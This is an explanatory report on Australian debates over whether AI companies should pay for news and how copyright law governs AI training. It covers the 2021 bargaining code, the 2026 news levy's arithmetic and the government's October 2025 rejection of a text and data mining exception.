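# The ABC and SBS call for AI companies to pay for news, and Anthropic's request for an opt-out copyright rule in Australia

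## The two requests and the law behind them

In submissions that became public at the start of October 2026, Australia's two national public broadcasters, the Australian Broadcasting Corporation (ABC) and the Special Broadcasting Service (SBS), asked the federal Parliament to make AI companies help pay for news. They want the News Bargaining Incentive extended to these companies. This August 2026 law charges large platforms a levy and reduces it by what they pay news businesses in deals. Anthropic, the American company behind the chatbot Claude, wants AI companies to be free to train models on Australian material unless the owner objects. Training builds a model by adjusting it on large amounts of copied text, sound or images. Owners would object through robots.txt, a text file that lists which parts of a website are open to crawlers, the programs that automatically visit and copy web pages.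 All three organisations wrote to Parliament's Joint Select Committee on Artificial Intelligence, according to *ABC and SBS want AI firms to pay for news* (Stan, 2026).

The broadcasters' request is mainly about payment, and Anthropic's is mainly about permission. Parliament could grant both requests or neither, because a government can charge a company that doesn't need permission, and an owner can give permission for free. People often confuse the two issues because copyright owners usually earn money by refusing permission until someone pays.

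### The broadcasters and the committee

The ABC dates from 1932 and runs national and local radio, television and one of the country's main news sites. Reuters' *Australia's ABC rejects AI copyright carveout, believes already been scraped* (2026) describes it as government-funded and independent. Nearly all its money comes from the federal budget, and its statute bars it from broadcasting advertisements. SBS grew out of radio services that began in the 1970s for migrants in their own languages. It is also mostly publicly funded, but it sells advertising as well, so unlike the ABC it loses income directly if people read its reporting inside a chatbot instead of visiting its site. Copyright does not depend on who financed a work, though an AI company might correctly point out that taxpayers have already paid for the ABC's journalism. The broadcasters are also asking for a scheme that would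 push AI companies into deals with Australian media in general, most of which has no public funding.

Both Houses of Parliament set up the committee on 20 August 2026. The opposition proposed it, the government agreed, and both sides supply members, according to *From patchwork to playbook*, a briefing from the law firm Clayton Utz (Webb, Newcomb and colleagues, 2026). Its terms of reference cover 13 areas, one of which is how AI interacts with copyright law, including the use of Australian creative, cultural and media content in training. The committee can invite submissions, question witnesses and recommend changes, but it cannot amend the Copyright Act, widen a levy, order a company to pay anyone or oblige the government to act on its advice.

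Governments can be slow to respond to committee reports. An earlier Senate committee on AI published its final report in November 2024, and the Australian Government (2026) tabled its response about sixteen months later, on 1 April 2026. The joint committee finished its work in about three months. According to Dynamic Business' *Parliament wants Australia to go its own way on AI*, the joint committee's final report of November 2026 made more than 40 recommendations, none of which is yet law.

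### One article, three uses

AI companies use news in three ways. Suppose the ABC publishes an 800-word report on an inquiry into a flood.

A crawler copies the page into a collection of billions of others, and a company trains a model on the collection. The training program has the model predict each small piece of text from the pieces before it, and adjusts the model's internal numbers slightly after each error. The company could then delete the page, but the flood report would still have a tiny influence on those numbers, mixed with the influence of every other page. Nobody can measure how often a later answer depends on it, so payment for training tends to be a lump sum for a whole archive. Permission has to come before training because nobody can easily remove one article's influence from a finished model.

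A week later someone asks a chatbot what the inquiry found. If the model finished training before the report appeared, the company's software has to fetch the ABC's page and give the model the text to answer from, which is called retrieval. The company knows which page it fetched and when, so it could pay for each fetch or offer a link that sends readers back to the ABC. The ABC can also change its mind and block future fetches. It might reasonably refuse training and allow retrieval in the hope of gaining readers, or do the reverse if it found that people read the chatbot's answer without clicking through.

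If the chatbot's answer prints four of the report's paragraphs word for word, it reproduces part of the article, whether the words came from training or retrieval. A licence to train need not cover this, and a publisher could charge separately for the right to display extracts. If the chatbot gives the same findings in its own words, the ABC probably has no copyright claim over the answer. Copyright protects the expression of an idea, not the idea itself. *Australia's new copyright laws make AI companies pay*, published in the University of Melbourne's Pursuit, describes this limit as a gap for AI developers to exploit. Copyright doesn't protect facts either, so anyone is free to retell what an ABC reporter learned about a failed levee, even if the reporter spent a fortnight at the hearings and that information is all the reader wanted.

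Newspapers have always rewritten each other's stories under this rule, which counts somewhat against treating AI answers as a special wrong, though no newspaper did it instantly for every reader who asked. Unlike copyright, a levy could charge for the value of reporting that the ABC has no right to stop others from using.

Bansal (2026), in *AI is learning from creators' work*, argues that a payment scheme assumes training can go ahead if the price is paid. That is true of a scheme in which a fee replaces the owner's consent, but not of every scheme. A levy like the News Bargaining Incentive doesn't change copyright law, so a company could pay it in full and still infringe.

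### What Australian copyright law forbids

Under section 31 of the Copyright Act 1968, the owner of a written work has the exclusive right to reproduce it in a material form, which includes a file on a server's disk. Under section 36(1), as reproduced in AustLII's free online text, *Copyright Act 1968* (1968), a person who is neither the owner nor licensed by the owner infringes copyright if that person "does in Australia, or authorizes the doing in Australia of" any act reserved to the owner. Copying a substantial part is enough, and courts consider the importance of the copied part as well as its length. Parallel sections protect recordings, films and broadcasts, so the ABC's radio and television output has much the same protection as its articles.

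Copying the flood report in a Sydney data centre for training therefore infringes copyright, even if no reader ever sees the copy, unless the company has a licence or an exception applies.

The main exceptions are called fair dealing. For written works, the sections listed in the Federal Register of Legislation (2019) cover research or study, criticism or review, parody or satire, reporting news, and court proceedings and professional legal advice. Elsewhere the Act adds access for people with a disability. The list is closed, so a judge cannot excuse any other use as fair dealing, however reasonable it seems. A use on the list must also be fair. When the government introduced the exception for parody and satire, it explained that such a use should still not be unfair in its effects on the copyright owner (quoted in the Queensland Law Handbook, 2026).

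An AI company might rely on two fair dealing purposes. The first is reporting news. AustLII's text of section 42 excuses a fair dealing that is "for the purpose of, or is associated with" news reporting, and in a newspaper or magazine the user must also acknowledge the source. Using a chatbot to answer a question about the flood is a little like reporting, but storing a million articles to build a general-purpose model is not. The second purpose is research or study, but *De Garis v Neville Jeffress Pidler* (1990) is discouraging for AI companies. A press-clipping firm had photocopied newspaper articles for paying clients and defended this by citing its clients' research. The Federal Court looked at the firm's own purpose, which was commercial, and found no fair dealing. Retrieving articles for a chatbot user looks similar, although a chatbot usually writes something new, while the clipping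 firm only copied.

The Act also excuses certain temporary copies made in the course of a communication or as part of a technical process of using a work. These provisions might help with retrieval, where a copy may last for seconds, but they are a poor fit for training, because companies keep their collections of copied works and reuse them.

Australia has no text and data mining exception, a rule that lets people copy protected works without permission for computer analysis, which can include AI training. Bell, of the Melbourne law firm Kalus Kenny Intelex, notes that the government ruled one out in October 2025. Dundas Lawyers, another Australian firm, warns anyone who trains AI to be cautious for this reason. No Australian court appears to have ruled on AI training, so the view that it needs a licence rests on the statute's fairly plain wording, not a judgment.

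The American fair use defence, by contrast, has no list of permitted purposes. A court weighs the purpose of the use, the nature of the work, how much the user took and the effect on the market for the original, and it can apply that test to technologies Congress did not foresee. The Australian Law Reform Commission, the federal government's law reform adviser, recommended in 2013 that Australia adopt fair use, but no government has done so.

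### Where the copying takes place

Section 36 applies to acts done "in Australia" because copyright is territorial, which means that each country's law governs the copying done there. If a company's crawler saves the ABC's flood report to a server in Virginia, the copy is made in Virginia, and an American court will judge it by American law, including fair use. The report is still protected there because the Berne Convention, the main copyright treaty, obliges the United States to protect Australian works as it protects American ones. The nationality of the author and the company doesn't affect which country's law applies. A company could therefore infringe copyright by copying an article in Sydney even if it could lawfully make the same copy in Virginia.

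The picture agency Getty Images ran into this problem when it sued Stability AI, which makes an image generator, in London. Getty dropped its claim about training during the trial because it had no evidence that the training had happened in Britain. It still argued, among other things, that the finished model was an infringing copy that Stability had brought into the country. The judge rejected that argument in November 2025 because the model did not store Getty's pictures. An Australian court would not have to follow a first-instance English decision, but a copyright owner who made the same argument there would face the same difficulty of showing that a model contains the work.

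Territoriality also explains why AI companies care about the law of a fairly small market. Kaye (2026), in *Anthropic tells Australia it's open to laws requiring reporting*, writes that Anthropic and OpenAI, the maker of ChatGPT, want Australia to relax its copyright law while they wait for approval of very large data centres planned in Sydney and regional Queensland. If a data centre in Queensland only answered questions with models trained elsewhere, copyright issues would arise only from retrieval and outputs. If a company copied works there to train a model, Australian law would apply to those copies and the company could not rely on fair use.

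US courts have not settled how far fair use protects AI companies. Two federal judges in California found for AI companies in June 2025. In *Bartz v. Anthropic*, Judge William Alsup held that training on books was fair use but that keeping pirated copies in a permanent library was not. Anthropic settled the claims over pirated books for $1.5 billion, with final approval in July 2026. In *Kadrey v. Meta*, Judge Vince Chhabria ruled for Meta because the authors had presented too little evidence of market harm, but wrote that such copying will often be illegal. On 29 September 2026 the Third Circuit, a federal appeals court, ruled against ROSS Intelligence, which had used case summaries from the legal database Westlaw to train a rival search tool. The court distinguished that tool from generative AI, so whether training generative AI is fair use remains open, as The Rio Times (2026) explains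 in *Where US Courts Stand on AI Training*. The combined suits by authors and news publishers against OpenAI and Microsoft, which come closest to the ABC's situation, were still pending in November, according to Authors Alliance (2026) in *The Big Amici Party in the OpenAI Copyright Infringement Litigation*. A news publisher that could prove that chatbot answers replace visits to its site would probably have a stronger case than the authors in *Kadrey* did.

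### What a new Australian law could change

Under an opt-out rule of the kind Anthropic wants, a company could train a model in Australia on any ABC page unless the ABC had objected in the set way. Today the company needs a licence first. The ABC could still refuse, but it would lose some bargaining power over any training the new data centres attract. The rule would not affect a model trained in Virginia last year. It also would not allow a chatbot to show a reader in Brisbane four paragraphs of the flood report, unless Parliament drafted the rule to cover outputs too.

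A stricter law has the same limit. Bell describes a government plan, announced in July 2026, to expressly prohibit any training on Australian works without authorisation, and doubts whether owners would have effective remedies when the training happens offshore. For training inside the country, such a law would mostly confirm what section 36 already implies. In its early advice of October, the committee complained that companies use Australian content to train models overseas without compensating its creators, according to Xinhua's *Australian inquiry calls for independent safety checks of AI companies* (2026). Changing the rules for copying in Australia would not address that complaint. It might also give companies a reason to keep training elsewhere, and Australian owners would then gain neither money nor control.

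To reach foreign training, Parliament would have to regulate something that happens in Australia, such as the sale of the finished product. The European Union has tried this with its AI Act, which requires companies that offer general-purpose models in the EU to have a policy for respecting European copyright law, including owners' opt-outs. The Act's preamble extends the duty to models trained anywhere in the world. A levy is another option, since it can apply to a company's business in Australia wherever the servers are. The broadcasters' proposal could in principle raise money from a model trained entirely in Virginia, but it would not give the ABC any say over whether the company used the ABC's reporting.

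## Payment for news, 2020 to August 2026

The levy is Australia's second attempt to make technology companies pay for news. The first, the News Media Bargaining Code of 2021, relied on the threat of compulsory arbitration. Google and Meta, the owner of Facebook and Instagram, signed more than 30 deals with publishers to avoid arbitration. But the code had a gap, and Meta stopped renewing its deals in 2024.

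### The 2021 code

In 2019 the Australian Competition and Consumer Commission (ACCC), the competition regulator, finished an inquiry into Google and Facebook. Publishers had lost advertising to the two companies while coming to depend on them for readers. No publisher could bargain for payment on its own, because Google would lose little by dropping any one newspaper, while the newspaper would lose much of its audience.

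The government first wanted a voluntary code but gave up on it in April 2020. The explanatory memorandum to the Australian Government's *Treasury Laws Amendment (News Media and Digital Platforms Mandatory Bargaining Code) Bill* (2021) gives two reasons. The regulator thought the platforms were unlikely to voluntarily agree to pay for content, and the coronavirus had sharply reduced advertising revenue.

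The first draft, in July 2020, left the ABC and SBS out of the payment rules because advertising was not their main source of income. Both asked the government to include them. SBS had the more obvious case because it competes with the platforms for advertising. The ABC committed to spending any net proceeds on regional and rural journalism. The bill the government introduced in December 2020 covered both broadcasters.

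Under the code, the Treasurer can designate platforms, whose duties then include negotiating in good faith with registered news businesses. These businesses produce "core news", which under the Act includes reporting, investigating or explaining issues that matter to public debate. If talks and mediation fail, each side gives arbitrators a final offer and they choose one of the two. If a publisher asks for A$30 million, the platform offers A$5 million and the arbitrators think A$15 million is fair, the publisher gets A$5 million because the platform's offer is closer. The publisher would have won if it had asked for A$20 million. Both sides therefore have a reason to make moderate offers or to settle before arbitration.

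Google threatened in January 2021 to close its search engine in Australia over the bill. In February, Facebook removed news for Australian users for about a week, and restored it after the government agreed to amendments (News Media Coalition, *Australia leads in forcing big tech to help fund the news sector*, 2026). One amendment required the Treasurer to consider the deals a platform had already made before designating it. That gave Google and Meta a fairly clear way to avoid arbitration.

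The code began on 3 March 2021. When the Australian Treasury reviewed its first year in *News Media and Digital Platforms Mandatory Bargaining Code* (2022), the Treasurer had not designated any company, but Google had made 23 agreements and Meta 13, some of them with groups of small publishers. The review concluded that the companies would probably not have made these deals without the code. Publishers said the same. They had an interest in praising the code, but the timing supports them, since Google's listed agreements start in June 2020, two months after the government ordered a mandatory code.

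The value of the deals is less certain because the contracts were confidential and the companies did not show them to the review. Three years later, the Australian Treasury's consultation paper *News Bargaining Incentive* (2025) repeated press estimates of A$200 million to A$250 million a year, including about A$70 million from Meta. Treasury could not verify these figures but had seen nothing to suggest they were wrong.

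The ABC had deals with both Google and Meta. It told the 2022 review that it had used the money to fill 57 regional positions, including reporters in ten places where it previously had none. SBS got a deal from Google but not from Meta, which began preliminary talks in February 2021 and ended them in July. SBS said it never received an explanation. Meta told the review that its budget was limited and that some publishers would inevitably miss out. Because Meta had not been designated, SBS could not take it to arbitration.

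### Why the code weakened

Meta's deals ran for three years, and in 2024 it declined to replace them. In *News Media Bargaining (Administration) Bill 2026, second reading debate*, the opposition senator Sarah Henderson accused Meta of breaking the law. Her accusation is doubtful, because the bargaining duties bind only designated platforms and no treasurer had designated Meta.

The government could have designated Meta then, but the code applies only to platforms that carry news. If Meta had removed news from Facebook and Instagram, the arbitrators would have had nothing to price. The threat was believable because Meta had blocked news in Canada in 2023 after a similar law passed there. A ban would also have hurt small publishers that relied on Facebook for readers but had no deal with Meta. According to Henderson, Rod Sims, who chaired the ACCC when it designed the code, favoured amending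 it to treat a platform as carrying news whether it did or not. The government preferred a levy.

Google kept paying, though apparently less. In August 2026, Scott Purcell, co-founder of the lifestyle site Man of Many, described Google's remaining arrangements as short renewals on reduced terms, in comments quoted by the Public Interest Journalism Initiative (PIJI). This is one publisher's account, and the contracts are still secret.

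### From announcement to law

The government announced the News Bargaining Incentive on 12 December 2024. The 2025 consultation paper said the government hoped to collect no revenue from it. Platforms that kept making deals on roughly the same scale as before would owe no levy, but those that refused would have to pay it even if they carried no news.

Draft legislation followed on 28 April 2026. In *Australia to charge Big Tech companies 2% levy*, Chen and Kaye (2026) reported a 2.25% charge on the local revenue of Meta, Google and TikTok. The terms changed three times in August.

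| | April draft | 3 August revision | Act |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rate | 2.25% | 2.5% | 2.75% |
| Revenue charged | All Australian revenue | Australian digital advertising revenue | Australian digital advertising revenue |
| News businesses needed for an offset | 4 | 6 | 8 |
| Value of a deal with a small publisher | 170% | 200% | 200% |
| Most that one publisher's deal can offset | 25% of the levy | about 17% | 25% |
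| Professional networks such as LinkedIn | Excluded | Included | Included |

The narrower revenue base excludes the parts of a technology company that have little to do with news. Daniel Mulino, the Assistant Treasurer, said in the Australian Treasury's *Interview with Melissa Clarke, AM, ABC Radio National* (2026) that the government did not want to discourage large technology companies from expanding in Australia. The change matters a lot for LinkedIn's owner, Microsoft, which earns most of its money from software and cloud computing. The government raised the rate to 2.5% to keep the expected total about the same.

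Large publishers disliked the 3 August version because it required more deals and lowered the cap on how much each deal could offset. Nine and News Corp, two of the biggest, argued that the lower cap undervalued the businesses that employ the most journalists, according to AdNews' *Last minute News Bargaining Incentive tweaks 'a meaningful improvement'* (2026). On 12 August the government reached an agreement with the opposition that restored the 25% cap and raised the number of deals to eight. Derek Wilding, a law professor writing for the University of Technology Sydney (UTS, 2026), pointed out that two or three large publishers could still take a quarter each, leaving the other publishers to share the remainder.

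The opposition also wanted a higher rate. Henderson complained that the government expected deals worth A$200 million to A$250 million a year when the 2021 deals were already worth at least A$250 million. She was treating the top of an unverified range as a minimum, but her argument succeeded, and the government raised the rate to 2.75% in the last two days before the final vote.

Both Houses passed the package on 20 August, according to a summary by the law firm Johnson Winter Slattery, *Changes to Australia's news media bargaining laws* (2026). Some reports of the vote give the wrong rate because of the late amendment. Stan's *Meta, Google, TikTok, and LinkedIn now face an Australian news law* (2026) and AdNews' *News Bargaining Incentive passes parliament* (2026) both give 2.5%, the figure in the bill as introduced. Reports of six deals describe the 3 August version. *Australia's Final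 News Bargaining Tax Revisions Fail to Address Fundamental Concerns* (2026), by the lobby group CCIA, whose members include Google and Meta, traces the changes and confirms that the enacted law requires eight deals. The package became law on 26 August and commenced the next day.

### How the levy works

The levy applies to a corporate group as a whole. KPMG's *Australia* (2026), the accounting firm's note on the Act, sets out two tests. The group must run a social media service with more than 5 million monthly users in Australia, or a search service with more than 10 million. It must also earn more than A$250 million a year from Australian digital advertising on those services. The government expects Google, Meta and TikTok to pass both tests, but Mulino said on 3 August that LinkedIn's advertising revenue might not have reached the threshold yet.

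The group then multiplies its Australian advertising revenue from two years earlier by 2.75%. The levy for 2026–27 therefore depends on advertising sold in 2024–25.

Next it subtracts the offset. Payments to registered news businesses count if they support news production or pay for making news available on the platform. Each dollar paid reduces the levy by A$1.50, or by A$2 if the publisher is a small or medium business, broadly one with turnover below A$50 million. A deal with one publisher can reduce the levy by at most a quarter, and the group gets no offset unless it has new spending with at least eight separate news businesses. If the offset exceeds the levy, the group can carry the excess forward but receives no refund.

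A platform with A$1 billion of Australian digital advertising revenue in the relevant year faces a levy of 2.75%, or A$27.5 million. It pays the full amount if it makes no deals.

To avoid the levy, the platform needs A$27.5 million of offsets from at least eight publishers, with no more than A$6.875 million from any one of them. It could pay three large publishers A$4.58 million each. Each dollar paid to them offsets A$1.50 of the levy, so each deal reaches the cap and the three together offset A$20.625 million. Five small publishers could supply the remaining A$6.875 million. Each dollar paid to them offsets A$2, so the platform would pay them A$3.44 million in total, or A$687,500 each. It would spend about A$17.2 million on news altogether and pay no levy.

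| The platform's choice | Spent on deals | Levy paid | Total cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| No deals | A$0 | A$27.5m | A$27.5m |
| Three large deals and four small ones | A$16.5m | A$27.5m | A$44.0m |
| Three large deals and five small ones | A$17.2m | A$0 | A$17.2m |

A platform that stops at seven deals is worse off than one that makes none, and it can't carry the spending forward. Signing an eighth publisher for less than A$700,000 saves the platform A$27.5 million, which in principle gives that publisher great bargaining power. But the platform can choose among dozens of small publishers, so none of them is likely to get a large payment.

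Tax rules make deals even more attractive. Companies can deduct the cost of news deals from their taxable profit, according to AdNews' *News Bargaining Incentive tweaks spark backlash* (2026), but the Australian Taxation Office's *News bargaining incentive* states that they cannot deduct the levy. For a platform that pays the 30% company tax rate on its Australian profits, the A$17.2 million of deals costs about A$12 million after tax.

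KPMG's account of the Act includes no minimum deal size. Four large publishers could therefore receive almost all the money while four small ones sign token contracts to meet the required number of deals. The Act's anti-avoidance rules would probably determine whether a platform could benefit from this arrangement, since they let the tax commissioner cancel the benefit of a scheme designed mainly to reduce the levy.

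Mulino estimated that, across the whole industry, platforms would pay A$200 million to A$250 million a year in deals, or A$350 million to A$400 million if they refused to make any. These figures come from the Australian Government's *Press conference, Canberra* transcript of 3 August and assume the 2.5% rate. At 2.75%, both ranges should be about 10% higher.

### Where the collected money goes

A second law, the News Journalism Payments Act, sends all of the levy to news businesses. Julie Eisenberg, a media researcher, writes for UTS (2026) that the formula first sets aside 10%, half for the newswire Australian Associated Press and half for grants to publishers with revenue under A$150,000. Registered news businesses share the other 90% according to how many editorial workers they employ. The count includes reporters, editors and some freelancers, but not presenters, narrators or people who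 mainly write opinion. A worker at a small, regional or remote publisher, or at one serving a diverse community, counts as 1.2 workers.

If the platform in the example refused all deals, A$2.75 million of its A$27.5 million would go to the newswire and the grants, and the other A$24.75 million would be divided among publishers using the headcount formula. A publisher with a tenth of the weighted workforce would receive A$2.475 million.

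News businesses as a group would therefore get A$10 million more from a platform that refused to bargain than from one that made the cheapest sensible deals. A large publisher might still prefer a deal, because it would need to employ nearly a fifth of the country's eligible editorial workforce to collect as much from the fund as the A$4.58 million it could get by contract. The law also does not stop a publisher with deals from claiming on the fund. Several submissions objected to this double payment without success.

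Publishers that take the money must maintain their editorial staff numbers for the following year, with some allowance for vacancies outside their control. This ties the payments to journalism more directly than the 2021 deals did, because publishers could spend the money they received under the code however they liked.

### The objections

When the government announced the scheme in 2024, Google said a targeted tax would endanger its existing deals. Meta said publishers chose to post on its services because they gained from doing so. Meta's argument has some force against the code, since a link on Facebook sends readers to the publisher for free. The government answers that a publisher cannot realistically refuse to appear on a platform most of its audience uses.

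CCIA's stronger objection is that a platform owes the levy even if it shows no news. Mulino has defended the scheme by saying that companies that use news should compensate those who produce it, but that reasoning doesn't apply to a company that uses none. The 2025 consultation paper made a better argument, that journalism is a public good that benefits even people who never read it, and that the companies that gained most from the move to online advertising should help pay for it. That argument supports a tax rather than a price for news, and the levy is easier to defend if the government admits this. The government also had a practical reason to include platforms without news, because exempting them would have recreated the gap in the code.

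The White House also objected, calling the draft "foreign extortion", AdNews reported. CCIA argues that the law breaches the Australia–United States Free Trade Agreement, which bars each country from making an advantage conditional on domestic content. It also argues that the law treats American companies worse than similar Australian ones, and it wants the US government to prepare trade measures in response. Mulino told reporters he was confident the law was consistent with Australia's obligations.

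The evidence that the levy discriminates against American companies is mixed. The thresholds do not mention nationality, and TikTok's parent company is Chinese, but three of the four companies the government expects the levy to cover are American. The complaint about domestic content seems stronger, because a platform gets its discount only by paying news businesses that serve an Australian audience. Eisenberg's research centre had argued for a simpler tax with a fair distribution and no deal-making. She suspects that American trade objections influenced the government's decision to tie the levy to the existing code instead.

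In the radio interview that the Australian Treasury published, Mulino said he was confident that platforms would keep carrying news in Australia because the market is very profitable for them. He said they would pay 50% more if they walked away from deals again. That is roughly right for deals with large publishers, where each dollar spent counts as A$1.50 of offset. The extra amount may not be enough to persuade Meta to make deals. Purcell argued that no platform would accept "a global precedent for a discount here", whatever the offset rate. A company that expects other countries to copy Australia could rationally pay the higher amount to avoid setting that precedent.

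### The first year

On 27 August, a week after the vote, Eisenberg wrote that the platforms had yet to show whether they would make deals, pay the levy or do some of each. Country Press Australia, which represents about 240 local and regional titles, said it was open to talks and would judge the law by the agreements that followed.

The first bills may be large whatever the platforms decide now. The law applies from the 2025–26 financial year, and Google and Meta report by calendar year, so their first period appears to have ended in December 2025, eight months before the law passed. Some platforms had few deals then. Transitional rules may reduce these bills by counting a wider range of contracts, including some advertising and some deals with unregistered publishers. The Australian Government's *Support for Australian journalism passes parliament* says a platform must finalise a deal before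 its reporting period ends to offset that period's levy. For companies on a calendar year, the next deadline is 31 December 2026. According to KPMG's description of the filing rules, returns for 2025–26 are due at about the same time.

The ABC and SBS can benefit from new deals just as they did under the code. Both are well above the size of a small publisher, so a platform would presumably offset A$1.50 for each dollar it paid them. The new law is better for SBS than the old one in one respect, because if Meta refuses a deal again, it still has to pay someone. The fund is open to registered news businesses, which seem to include both broadcasters, but the formula is less generous to radio and television than to newspapers because it leaves out presenters.

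### Why AI services are outside the law

The Act covers social media and search engines, but not search services that rely solely or primarily on large language models, the type of AI behind chatbots. It still covers a search engine that only uses such a model to summarise its results. Google therefore owes the levy on advertising in its search engine even when an AI summary appears above the links, but a stand-alone chatbot that gives a similar answer is not covered.

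KPMG describes the excluded services as those that answer without searching the internet, but many chatbots now search the web before they answer. Under the wording Johnson Winter Slattery gives, such a chatbot is probably still excluded, because it relies mainly on a language model. Deleting the exclusion alone would not raise much money from a company that earns most of its revenue from subscriptions, since the levy applies only to advertising revenue.

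The government deliberately left AI out of the levy. Mulino said on 3 August that the Attorney-General was leading a separate process on AI, with the Prime Minister closely involved, which would include copyright and payment for creative work. He said the levy was about platforms that share news in its existing form, whereas AI might use news to produce something new.

The distinction is reasonable, but copyright reform may not fill the gap, because copyright does not protect the facts in a news report. Wilding objected that the government was asking publishers to trust its separate plan when it could have dealt with AI in the same package.

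## The copyright exception proposed and rejected, August to December 2025

The copyright process Mulino pointed to was already well under way when he spoke. In August 2025 the Productivity Commission, the federal government's independent economic adviser, asked whether Australia should let people copy protected works for text and data mining without permission. The government ruled that out less than three months later, but it kept considering schemes that would let AI companies use works without asking each owner, provided they paid.

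### What the Commission proposed

Treasurer Jim Chalmers had asked the Productivity Commission to find reforms that would raise productivity growth. The Commission published its interim report, *Harnessing data and digital technology*, on 5 August 2025, according to *Should text and data mining of copyright works be permitted*, a note by the law firm Simpsons. The interim report used copyright as a case study in how Australia could adapt existing law to AI instead of writing special AI laws.

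The Commission listed three options. The government could change nothing and leave copyright owners to enforce their rights. It could make licensing easier, for instance through collecting societies, which license many owners' works together and share out the money. Or it could add text and data mining to the purposes that fair dealing allows. The Commission recommended none of these and asked for comments, including on whether an exception should cover only non-commercial uses. Allens' *Harnessing AI and data through a new regulatory blueprint* (2025) pointed out that the version the Commission put forward for comment had no such limit.

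The legal argument for an exception came from the Australian Law Reform Commission's 2013 report, which described data mining as a "non-expressive" use. A program that looks for patterns in ten thousand medical papers uses their facts, which copyright does not protect, rather than their wording. This reasoning fits the medical papers well but is a weaker fit for a chatbot, which is trained on prose in order to write prose, sometimes for the same readers.

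The Commission's economic case for the exception was modest. It thought Australians would have access to large AI models with or without one. Companies trained those models overseas, and it was unclear whether an exception would persuade them to train in Australia. The Commission thought an exception was more likely to help research institutions and medical technology firms that wanted to build smaller, specialised models. *Australia's Productivity Commission proposes fair dealing for text and data mining*, a critical post on Wolters Kluwer's copyright law blog, replied that firms building small models from valuable material could probably afford to pay for it.

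The Commission said the exception would not be a "blank cheque", because each use would also have to be fair. For research or study, the Copyright Act already tells courts to consider:

- the purpose and character of the use
- the nature of the work
- whether the user could get the work within a reasonable time at an ordinary commercial price
- the effect on the work's market or value
- how much of the work the user copied

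If the same factors applied to data mining, a court could easily find it unfair for a company to copy SBS's whole news archive to train a commercial chatbot. The company would have taken entire articles that SBS might have licensed, and the chatbot might draw readers away from SBS. A university that copied the archive to study how bushfire reporting had changed would have a much better case. The exception might therefore have given large AI companies little protection when they trained on news, but nobody could be sure before a court ruled. The Wolters Kluwer critic warned that a ruling could take decades because Australians rarely litigate, and preferred an exception with clear limits written into the Act.

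### SBS's objection

The Commission received hundreds of submissions about the exception. SBS (2025) wrote in September that Parliament should not introduce one "in any form". SBS argued that limiting the exception to fair or non-commercial uses would not help, because AI developers do not disclose what they train on. This is a serious problem for the fairness test, because owners cannot challenge the fairness of a use in court if they never learn of it.

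SBS offered no evidence that any company had trained a model on its material. It warned that companies would take its news, television and audio if the exception became law. To show that unauthorised copying was already happening, it cited the BBC's threat of legal action against an AI start-up, a newspaper report that AI companies were crawling Nine's news sites ten times a second, Anthropic's settlement with book authors, and the Commission's statement that developers were already training large models on unlicensed works. Together, these examples make it likely that companies had copied some SBS material too, but they don't show which companies did so, how much they took or where they made the copies. The secrecy that SBS complained about partly explains this lack of evidence. SBS could have reported crawler visits from its server logs, though a visit doesn't prove that training followed.

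SBS's evidence of financial harm was also indirect. It cited a study which found that a site ranked first in search results could lose about 79% of its traffic for a query if an AI summary appeared above the link. That harm comes from showing summaries to readers, and a ban on unlicensed training would not necessarily stop it. SBS noted that the number of Australian journalists fell by 19% in the decade to 2021, but that was before ChatGPT was released.

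SBS asked the government to state in the Act that only the copyright owner may authorise training. It said existing law in Australia and overseas was unclear on this point, but the Commission read the Australian Act as already requiring a licence. SBS also wanted developers to disclose their training material, stop their products reproducing protected works and negotiate licences on fair terms. It asked for better tools to block crawlers and for labels or watermarks that keep copyright information attached to a file.

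Disclosure disadvantages developers, who treat their choice of data as a trade secret. As a compromise, the European Union requires them to publish a summary, which a coalition of 40 rights holder organisations has criticised as too vague.

SBS also suggested that AI developers might negotiate with publishers if the government amended the News Media Bargaining Code or introduced an effective News Bargaining Incentive, which it had yet to draft. This suggestion anticipated the broadcasters' 2026 request.

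### The technology industry's case

Scott Farquhar, a co-founder of the software company Atlassian and chair of the Tech Council of Australia, argued that Australia could host data centres for all of Southeast Asia but that its copyright law was an obstacle. He said Australia was an outlier because the United States and Europe had fair use or data mining exceptions. Microsoft asked for an exception covering publicly available data and said a British study had found benefits for research, finance and healthcare as well as for AI companies. The Productivity Commission's *Harnessing data and digital technology* (2025), the final report of the inquiry, quotes both.

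Their best argument is that some material is impractical to license. A developer can find the owner of a newspaper archive and offer a price. But the rest of the open web has, by some estimates, more than 200 million active sites. Many have no named owner, and each adds so little to a model that finding its owner costs more than the licence is worth. Common Crawl, a free archive of web pages, estimates that it supplies 70% to 90% of the training data for many language models. Meta gave the example of a model trained only on licensed stock photographs, which might recognise an elephant in a magazine but miss one in a child's drawing.

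Public institutions made a related argument. CSIRO, the national science agency, said its researchers could not confidently rely on the existing exception for research or study. The body that handles copyright for schools complained that schools' current licence requires them to pay for web pages whose owners never expected payment.

The claim about investment is weaker. The Wolters Kluwer critic argued that if copyright law decided where companies train models, they would already have moved to Japan or Singapore, which have the broadest exceptions. As of May 2025, the United States had just under three quarters of the world's computing capacity for AI, and all countries outside the United States, China and the European Union together had less than 7%. The Commission found no Australian modelling of what an exception would do. A British estimate put the gain in related investment at £0.8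 billion to £1.8 billion, which the Commission called very modest for an economy of that size. It also noted that electricity costs and skilled workers affect where companies train. Farquhar was right that other countries have exceptions, but as far as the Commission knew, only Singapore had introduced one with AI training in mind, and no country had added one since ChatGPT appeared in late 2022.

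### The decision of 26 October

Attorney-General Michelle Rowland ruled out a text and data mining exception on Sunday 26 October 2025, before the Commission's final report. In the media release *Albanese Government to ensure Australia is prepared for future copyright challenges*, she said the government was consulting on other updates to copyright law. She objected that the exception would let developers use Australian works "for free and without permission", and added that there were no plans to weaken copyright protections when it comes to AI. She repeated the decision on ABC radio the next morning, according to Wijesena and Wong in *3 Key Takeaways from Australia's Latest AI Copyright Law Reform Announcement*.

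Rowland ruled out the exception without qualification and made no allowance for research or other non-commercial uses. She used the word "broad" only for what technology companies had requested. Some readers still saw room for a narrower exception. Templeman (2025), the government's Special Envoy for the Arts, described the decision as a refusal to allow "broad-scale mining". *Creators first* (2025), a commentary by the law firm Mallesons, suggested that consultation might yet support "a more qualified fair dealing exception".

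Rowland gave three questions to the Copyright and AI Reference Group, which the Attorney-General's Department had run since her predecessor announced it in December 2023. The department's *Copyright and Artificial Intelligence Reference Group (CAIRG)* page lists the ABC, SBS, Google, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI among the participants, but not Anthropic. The group met on 28 October.

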